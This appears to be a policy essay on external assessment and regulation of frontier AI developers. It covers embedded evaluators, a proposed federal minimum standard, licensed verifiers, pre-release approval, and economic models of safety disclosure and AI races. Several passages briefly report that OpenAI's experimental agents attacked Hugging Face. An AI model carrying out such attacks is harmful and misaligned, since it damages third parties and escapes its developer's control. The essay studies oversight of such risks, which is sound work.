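OpenAI's terms are more restrictive in some respects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell the public whether these limits affected its conclusions and which access requests OpenAI refused. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

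Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are sensible, but they work best when an assessor already has documents to support what an employee said.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. It wants time to fix problems before the public hears of them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing a flaw early can help attackers. This reason for delay is much weaker when assessors find that a company broke a promise, since attackers can't exploit that. The European code normally caps these delays.

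### Who the evaluators depend on

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it but says pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. An unpaid nonprofit evaluator still depends on the developer for access, which the developer can decline to renew.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for that role. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would often have to step aside. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI developer, can't remove its supervisors.

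METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is stronger, because Anthropic had no legal duty to act when METR found the February report unconvincing and the August one far from adequate.

### A federal minimum standard

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed in August 2026 to give such findings legal force. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would let developers keep writing their own safety frameworks but require each one to meet a federal minimum. The rules would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI in the past year. So unlike SB 53's heavier duties, they could apply to a well-funded start-up with no revenue.

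Each framework would have to cover five dangers: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each, the developer would state how it tests for the danger and why those tests are sufficient, what result would trigger a response, and when it would tell the government. A named officer would be responsible for carrying this out. The duties would apply to models a company uses internally as well as those it sells.

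A regulator would set the minimum and revise it on a fixed cycle, drawing on companies' published commitments, government analysis, independent research and its own examiners' findings. If one developer proved that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next cycle. Technical requirements could change as the science improved, but the margin of safety could never fall below the previous level.

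The plan leaves the regulator to define adequacy. That is reasonable for a fast-moving technology, but much would depend on how strict the regulator was. A minimum near the median in SaferAI's study would require little change from the leading companies, while one built from the best existing commitments would require every company to improve. The rule against lowering safety margins could also cause problems if the regulator made a mistake, because a developer that wanted to drop a useless test would have to prove that the test added no safety.

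ARI separates checks on compliance from checks on adequacy, though government examiners would do both at first. Some would test models, while a standing team would examine how each company works, much as the Federal Reserve's supervisors do at the largest banks. Examiners can find through testing that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing, or discover that the company never ran a test it had promised. Incident reports and protected whistleblowers could prompt extra examinations.

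Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI had taken over their research, and report any major change within four business days. ARI wants figures that an examiner can audit, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI-produced work that a person checks. The reports would give the government some of the information that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, without revealing it to rivals.

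Proposals also differ on how federal rules should affect state law. Under ARI's plan, compliance with a federal rule would count as compliance with a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. States could still set higher standards. A federal draft would instead override state laws for three years. If Congress did that without setting its own minimum standard, developers' current legal duties could end before new ones replaced them.

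### Private verifiers

Some proposals would let the government license private bodies to verify what developers do. ARI accepts this for compliance, but only once enough competent verifiers exist, and it thinks no healthy market exists today. The handover would happen separately for each of the five dangers, in three phases:

1. The government carries out every required examination.
2. The government and a licensed verifier chosen by the developer both examine the company.
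3. Two licensed verifiers examine it, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government.

The government would still carry out some examinations in every phase, so that its staff kept their skills and could check the verifiers' work. It would never delegate judgements of adequacy.

ARI expects to need private help because of the number of examinations. With two examinations for each of five dangers, six developers would need 60 per cycle, not counting incidents, and twenty would need 200 if that many passed the threshold.

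ARI's proposal tries to keep verifiers from seeking to please the developers they examine. Developers would pay fees into a fund controlled by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Verifiers would rotate, and rules would restrict staff from moving between verifiers and the developers they examine. If two examinations of the same developer disagreed widely, the disagreement would prompt a review, much as conflicting estimates for one borrower could alert a bank supervisor.

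Liability is harder to settle. A verifier might refuse to enter the market if one missed danger could bankrupt it, so ARI would allow verifiers limited protection from liability while the government is also checking. That protection would shrink once the public depended on the verifier's work. Developers would get no immunity for passing an examination. Immunity would give them less reason to fix a danger that their verifier had missed, though they may find it unfair to pay for verification and still face lawsuits.

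### Approval before release

The strictest form of outside checking makes a developer wait for permission, as oil operators do in British waters. The American government came close to this on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order in June had called for voluntary government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare nevertheless described the result as a licensing system in practice.

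Requiring approval before release has an advantage over the European arrangement, which lets developers release a model first. The developer has to persuade the regulator that the model is safe, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. Developers also gain time by providing good evidence at the start. Approval matters most for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

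But approval would need an adequacy standard even more than inspection does, because officials would have to know when to refuse a release. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases based on "unspecified criteria". Companies can't prepare to meet criteria they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

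Approval at release also comes too late for some dangers. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, so a rule about releases would not have applied to them. Reviews could cause harmful delays too. If a developer produced a better model every two months and each review took 60 days, it would get permission to release one model just as the next was ready. During each review, users would go without the new model, including those who wanted it to find and repair security flaws.

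ARI would require each framework to state the conditions under which the developer must stop, rather than requiring routine approval. In an emergency, named senior officials could halt development or use of a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

However, ARI also suggests that a developer should halt whenever someone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, until the dispute is settled. An examiner's objection would then have nearly the same effect as a refusal of approval. ARI sets time limits for emergency orders but none for these disputes, so a mistaken examiner might hold up a safe model for months.

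### Costs, secrets and smaller firms

Good checking is expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, or at least $400 million a year between them. That money is an investment in a new field, so it doesn't show what one audit costs, but it suggests how much skilled labour the work may need. Evaluators also compete with developers for the same specialists, so some of the people who examine safeguards would otherwise be building them.

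The cost would weigh more heavily on smaller developers. A $20 million examination would take 0.2% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 20% of the budget of one that spends $100 million. ARI's spending threshold protects most start-ups, but a company just above it would still pay a far larger share of its budget than the leading developers. A regulator could reduce this disparity by charging fees in proportion to spending.

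The need for secrecy gives companies a stronger objection to outside checking than their critics sometimes admit. Every assessor who can see training methods or unreleased models is another person a thief could bribe or hack. OpenAI therefore requires its assessors to work in a secure environment on its premises, disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods. These precautions make sense, but a company that alone decides what is too sensitive to show can also hide its mistakes from assessors. A government examiner with a legal right of access could at least contest the company's decision.

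Opponents also fear that the largest companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". OpenAI also wants national rules, and both it and Amodei's company, Anthropic, have a head start on rivals that have no embedded evaluators.

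That is a good reason to keep developers from writing the standard or choosing all their own examiners. It is a weaker reason to have no standard, because each developer would then keep deciding for itself what is good enough. Under ARI's proposal, the whole system would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it, with reviews beforehand. The deadline would give critics a chance to remove checks that had produced only paperwork, but companies could also use it to remove checks that had worked.

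## When competition rewards safety and when it rewards the minimum

Carmakers redesigned their cars to earn good crash ratings that no law required, while German banks could lend more by understating their risks. Economic models help to explain why improving safety was profitable for carmakers but understating risk was profitable for banks, and to judge which industry frontier AI resembles more. The figures in this section's worked examples are illustrative.

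### Why a safe firm would tell its customers

Two papers explain why firms might publish safety results even if no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The seller knows the number in each box and may stay silent, but can't lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. The buyer also concludes that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them.

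Suppose three AI developers sell models to hospitals, which worry about leaks of patients' records. If hospitals knew how safe each model was, they would pay $100 a month per user for the safest, $50 for the next and $30 for the worst. While all three developers stay silent, hospitals can't tell them apart and pay the average:

($100 + $50 + $30) ÷ 3 = $60

The safest developer can do better by publishing its test results and charging $100. Hospitals then know that a silent developer is one of the other two, whose models are worth $40 on average. The middle developer can get $50 by publishing, so it publishes too. Only the worst is still silent, and hospitals pay it $30. Economists call this unravelling.

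Quality is fixed in this example, but the prices show why firms might compete to raise it. If the middle developer made its model as safe as the best one, it could charge $50 more.

### Where the argument breaks down

If hospitals can't check the claims, the worst developer can publish the same glowing report as the best. Hospitals will ignore both and pay $60 for any model, so the safest developer can't recover what it spent on safety. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, a claim too vague to verify. A claim to have "industry-leading safeguards" has the same problem. Buyers must also know that the developer has test results, because a developer that never ran a test can stay silent without admitting to a bad result.

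Disclosure may also be expensive. If outside testing and lost trade secrets cost each developer $25 per user, the safest developer still publishes because it keeps $75. The middle developer would keep only $25 if it published, so it stays silent and gets $40, as does the worst developer. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research showing that when disclosure is costly, only firms above a certain quality disclose. A law could force the others to publish, but if cost is the only reason they stay silent, the law may cost more than the information is worth.

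Some buyers don't treat a developer's silence as a bad sign. If hospitals keep paying $60 to any developer that publishes nothing, the middle developer loses $10 by being honest. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested how people respond to silence in an experiment where some players could reveal or hide private information. Those players revealed good news and hid bad news. Many of the players on the other side were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback, which buyers can't get about disasters that have never happened.

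Even suspicious buyers have limited time. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only a few facts, the seller will present the most favourable ones. The buyer can only assume that the rest are no better than the worst fact shown. A developer that publishes a long safety report with a short summary has plenty of room to select favourable facts for the summary.

Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin explain that cigarette makers are reluctant to reveal long-term harm even if their own brand is less harmful, because the information could put people off smoking altogether. An AI developer that advertised its model as the least likely to help a terrorist would have a similar problem.

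Independent raters can check companies' claims, but they have incentives of their own. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds. A company that can approach several agencies and publish only the best rating will look better than it is, even if every agency is honest. Motorists may likewise prefer emissions-testing garages that pass cars that should fail. More competition among AI evaluators could therefore make published evaluations less reliable, unless someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator.

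The biggest problem with relying on competition to reduce catastrophic AI risks is that the harm falls mostly on people who aren't customers, as with pedestrians and crash ratings. If each of the three models is worth $60 to the hospital whatever its biological safeguards, the safest developer can publish free and perfectly verified evidence and still get only $60, and it may get less if its filters sometimes block legitimate medical questions. Better disclosure can't fix this, because it doesn't create a buyer who wants the safeguard.

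### What one more safeguard is worth

A firm that already meets the legal minimum and cares only about profit will add another safeguard if

sales gained + liability and penalties avoided − cost − value of time lost to rivals

is greater than zero. Suppose an AI developer is considering two safeguards that no law requires. One stops its model from leaking customers' data and delays the launch by a week. The other stops the model from helping to make biological weapons and delays the launch by three weeks. Each week of delay costs $20 million in business lost to rivals.

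| $ million | Protecting customers' data | Blocking help with weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Sales gained | +60 | +5 |
| Liability and penalties avoided | +10 | +10 |
| Cost | −30 | −30 |
| Time lost to rivals | −20 | −60 |
| Total | +20 | −75 |

The developer adds the data safeguard but leaves out the weapons safeguard, even if the weapons safeguard would cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by half a percentage point. That reduction is worth $500 million to the public.

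Competition then improves data protection further. Once rivals have copied the safeguard, it no longer attracts new customers, but any firm that dropped it would lose some. A firm that wants an advantage has to find another improvement. Carmakers went through this cycle with crash tests.

Liability could make a developer take more account of the harm it causes others, though bankruptcy limits how much it would pay. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they gain a lot from being first. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make those companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

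If a law requires every developer to add the weapons safeguard and all of them obey, none loses time to a rival or gains sales. Each developer's loss shrinks from $75 million to $20 million, which is the safeguard's cost minus the liability it avoids. This may be one reason leading developers ask for binding rules. But a developer that secretly skips the safeguard while its rivals obey still comes out $75 million ahead. If the state catches one cheat in four, the penalty has to exceed $300 million to deter cheating. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover would reach $300 million for a company with a turnover of about $10 billion.

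OpenAI's experience suggests that cost and delay are substantial. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it said that tighter security during training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. It then called for a stronger SB 53 that would require monitoring of new models during training and testing. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

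### Racing to build the first powerful AI

The value of lost time depends on how much a company gains by being first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the extreme case, in which several teams race to build one transformative AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

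A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest version, the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, perhaps because nobody knows how hard the problem is. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1 case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

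s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that skill can vary by twice as much as a team gains by abandoning all precautions:

| | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
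| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing about capability raises the danger because a team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader also reacts to the team just behind. If enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, the leader sets its safety at 0.3, accepting a 70 per cent risk of disaster. The second team could then catch up only by cutting its own safety to zero, which would make disaster certain and so be no better for that team than losing. If neither team knew anything about capability, both would choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues find a partial exception when skill matters little and enmity is low. Making everyone's capability public can then be safer than each team knowing only its own.

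The harmful information in this result is about capability, not precautions, so the result doesn't show that publishing safety frameworks is dangerous. But safety reports often contain both kinds of information, which is a reason to give some results to a regulator without publishing them.

The model also assumes that each team chooses its level of safety once, without being able to respond to what the others do, and that one winner takes everything. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants often do well in other industries because they can learn from the leader's research and wait for the rules to become clear. Competition in AI may also be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no point at which one firm wins. If being first is worth less than the model assumes, firms have less reason to cut safety to get there.

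### When rivals hold back

In newer models, firms can watch one another and react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if they race and 4 per cent if they advance only as fast as safety research. Under the model's formula, the two firms gain from slowing down if racing carries a yearly disaster risk of at least about 6 per cent, because that risk cancels the extra growth. The public would want them to slow down at a far lower risk, but these firms count only their own profits. Firms that also cared about harm to others would slow down at a lower risk than these firms would.

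Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low. When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable and they hold back. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can persist, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make restraint more likely.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, transparency helps sustain a mutual slowdown. A firm that can hide its internal progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the slowdown more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues get the opposite result because the teams in their model can't respond to each other. Real developers can, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to whether a slowdown would last. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about transparency still applies where developers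 have no shared understanding that they will slow down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more pessimistic model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Because a catastrophe would hurt every competitor whoever caused it, that risk doesn't affect each one's choice between moving first and letting a rival move first, which leaves only the fear of losing. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is largely about whether one firm's restraint reduces the total danger. It does if the rival will slow down in return, but it may not if the rival will go ahead regardless.

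*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing the same resources among more competitors shifts those resources towards speed. So a policy that helps new developers enter the market could make competition over safety harder to sustain, even if it lowers prices.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an AI race. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

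The researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. In a later analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, with nearly double the odds in one of the full statistical models, other things being equal. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence was less consistent. The experiment is modest evidence about companies, because the researchers looked for these patterns only after their main prediction had failed and the players risked only their own payoff. Still, it suggests that a visible cut in safety by one developer could influence its rivals more than a warning about the level of danger.

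Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

- Each company trusts that the others will be careful.
- All of them gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- A careful company loses little if a rival turns out to be careless.
- A careless company gains little from a careful rival.
- All of them lose a lot if everyone is careless.

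These conditions affect one another. Suppose one company's payoffs are as follows:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Company is careless | 12 | 4 |

Carelessness pays 2 more whatever the rival does, so both companies are careless and get 4 each, although they could have had 10. Now let fines or lost customers cut the payoff from exploiting a careful rival from 12 to 8. If p is the chance that the rival is careful, being careful pays when

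10p + 2(1 − p) > 8p + 4(1 − p)

which means p must be above 50 per cent. If a long contract with a loyal customer also raised the payoff from being careful alone from 2 to 3, p would need to be only above a third. Penalties don't have to do all the work, because they also reduce the amount of trust that cooperation needs. Outside checking can supply some of that trust, provided that rivals believe the checkers.

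### Who pays for safety

Customers may pay for safety when they can see it and it protects them. Haugh and Bedi (2023), in *Valuing Corporate Compliance*, asked more than 1,600 people to choose among phones, dining tables and credit cards with different features. Participants would pay more for products from companies with strong compliance programmes, especially when the programme dealt with a risk connected to the product. They valued a phone maker's privacy programme more than a choice of colours or extra storage.

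People made these choices in a survey that described the programmes, which shops usually don't do. A privacy programme also protects the person who buys the phone, so the result supports the data safeguard in the earlier example much more than the weapons safeguard. Haugh and Bedi accept that a customer's willingness to pay doesn't show that a programme works. A company that complied only on paper could earn the same premium as long as customers couldn't tell the difference.

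*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that several prominent safety researchers resigned from leading developers in 2024, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, because they thought commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. Resignations give a company a reason to be more careful if it struggles to replace good staff, but they also leave fewer people inside to object to later decisions.

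By September 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed a letter urging the US government to support tools for slowing frontier AI development, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The signatories asked for international action, and signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, so the letter is better evidence that researchers want shared restraint than that they would leave one company for a safer one.

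Anthropic's record share sale doesn't settle whether investors care about safety. Comparing OpenAI's contract renewals, resignations and insurance premiums after the Hugging Face attack with those of its rivals would be more informative. Insurers could put significant pressure on developers, as they did in nuclear power, but to set premiums they would need safety results that can be compared across developers.

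### What binding promises do to their wording

Laws that make companies follow their own safety frameworks can spread good practice to companies that never volunteered for it. Zhang and colleagues describe how the main parts of voluntary frameworks, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards planned in advance, now appear in California and New York law and in the European code. The European code's state-of-the-art requirement can spread a single safeguard in the same way.

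This helps the developer that went first, but it may then be unable to drop a safeguard that proves useless, so some companies may prefer to try new safeguards quietly. Dranove and Jin describe a similar worry among sellers, who may not publish a good score today if they would then have to publish a worse one later.

The legal duty also gives each company a reason to promise less exactly. Imagine two developers that do identical safety testing. One promises "20 days of testing by two outside teams", and the other promises "appropriate external testing". Each has a 10 per cent chance of falling short in a given year, and a proven breach would cost $50 million in fines and lost reputation. An outsider can prove a breach of the exact promise nine times in ten, but a breach of the vague one only once in ten. The expected costs are

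exact promise: 0.1 × 0.9 × $50 million = $4.5 million

vague promise: 0.1 × 0.1 × $50 million = $0.5 million

Being clear costs the more informative developer $4 million a year, so it will be clear only if customers, staff or regulators give it rewards worth at least that much.

An adequacy standard can remove the financial advantage of vagueness. If a regulator had a 50 per cent chance of rejecting the vague promise, and rejection caused a delay costing $20 million, the expected cost of vagueness would rise by $10 million and the exact promise would be cheaper. The European code gives the AI Office grounds to reject a weak justification. New York's law is less demanding and requires large developers to "describe in detail" how they assess catastrophic risks. A detailed description can still be inadequate, but the requirement makes a one-line promise harder to defend.

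OpenAI has made both vague and exact promises. In 2018 it said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A breach would be hard to prove, because OpenAI could say that no rival qualified. The Preparedness Framework was more exact and more useful to the public, but its exactness also made it easier for the Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of breaking it.

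Researchers could measure which effect is larger by counting the commitments in each framework that include a number, a deadline or a named test, before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. If the count fell at developers the law covers but not at others, the law probably made commitments vaguer. If several developers adopted the same specific commitment soon after one of them showed it was workable, good practice was probably spreading. The count would have to include the separate documents that companies write for regulators.

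### The cases side by side

Firms had a reason to exceed the legal minimum mainly in two situations. In the first, customers benefited from safety and could compare it, as with cars. In the second, one firm's accident would hurt all the others and a regulator backed up the industry's own inspectors, as in nuclear power. Official approval did not stop German banks from misreporting their risks. Frontier AI developers are under strong time pressure, and the worst harms from their systems would fall mostly on outsiders. The entries for shared reputation and time pressure are rough judgements.

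| Case | Measurable results | Outside checking | Adequacy standard | Penalties | Customers bear the harm | Shared reputation | Time pressure | Observed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State toxics planning | Yes, self-reported | Little | No | None for ignoring the plan | Mostly neighbours | Some | Low | Reported releases fell 30% more than elsewhere |
| US meat plants | Yes, official tests | Government inspectors | Yes, weakened in 2001 | Possible closure | Yes, but they can't see it | Some | Low | Contamination of chicken halved, then rose again |
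| North Sea platforms | Partly, through leaks | Regulator | Yes, but loose | Can't operate without approval | Mostly workers | Some | Some | Serious leaks became rarer |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Few before the crashes | Mostly Boeing staff | Yes | Refusal to certify | Passengers, not the airlines that buy | Low | High | Regulator missed the danger |
| German banks' models | Only after defaults | Supervisors | Model approval | More capital for reporting more risk | Partly | Some | Low | Banks understated risk |
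| Water reports | Yes | Mostly self-tested | Legal limits | Yes | Yes, but few can switch | Low | Low | Violations fell by about a third |
| Restaurant grades | Yes | Government inspectors | Hygiene rules | Lost customers | Yes | Low | Low | Scores rose, effect on illness unproven |
| Mine-safety records | Yes | Government inspectors | Safety rules | Fines and falling shares | Workers | Low | Some | Injuries fell 13% more than elsewhere |
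| Car crash ratings | Yes | Independent testers | Legal minimum | Lost sales | Yes, for people in the car | Low | Some | Several makers exceeded the law |
| Responsible Care | Yes, but no targets | None at first | No | Expulsion, unused in early years | Mostly neighbours | High | Low | No faster cuts in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents |
| Nuclear power (INPO) | Yes | Industry and regulator | Yes | Insurance costs, possible shutdown | Mostly neighbours | High | Low | Large gains, cause uncertain |
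| Voluntary AI frameworks | Few comparable | By invitation | No | Reputation only | Not the worst harms | Some | High | Firms copied structure, then loosened promises |
| California's SB 53 | Few comparable | No inspections | No | Up to $1 million per violation | Not the worst harms | Some | High | Disputed promises, no known fine |
| EU code | Some, chosen by the firm | AI Office and evaluators | Yes, but vague | Up to 3% of turnover | Not the worst harms | Some | High | Information requests, no fine yet |
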